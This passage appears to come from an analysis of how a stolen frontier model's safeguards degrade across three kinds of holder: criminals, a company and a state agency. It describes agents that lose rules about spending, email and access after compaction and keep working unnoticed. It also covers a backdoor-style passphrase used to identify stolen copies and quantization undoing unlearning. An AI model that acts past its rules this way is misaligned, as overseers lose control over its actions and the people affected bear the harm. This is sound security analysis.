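A criminal group has the least reason to care about lost refusals. It can already get thousands of open models without refusals for free, and any damage from careless agents would fall mostly on other people. It is also the least likely of the three to get a frontier model, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's current security may be enough to stop criminals, according to The Free Press Journal.

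A company has the most to lose from weaker refusals, because its staff or customers could misuse the model and the company would be responsible. It would also struggle to sell access openly because, as Banerjee points out, a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and later use it to recognise a stolen copy. So a company would probably keep the model for internal work, where it would depend on its own rules about spending, email and access. In Chen's tests, compaction erased such rules most often.

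A state agency is the most likely owner of a stolen copy. Its engineers could compare builds properly, and it might welcome some of the changes, such as the return of dangerous knowledge that the developer had tried to remove. Wee and colleagues cite a finding that quantized models recovered up to 83% of the information that unlearning had removed.

The agency would have more trouble with long-running research agents. The agency's staff would notice a refusal at once because it stops the work, but an agent that has lost a rule keeps working, and they would have to read its logs to find out.
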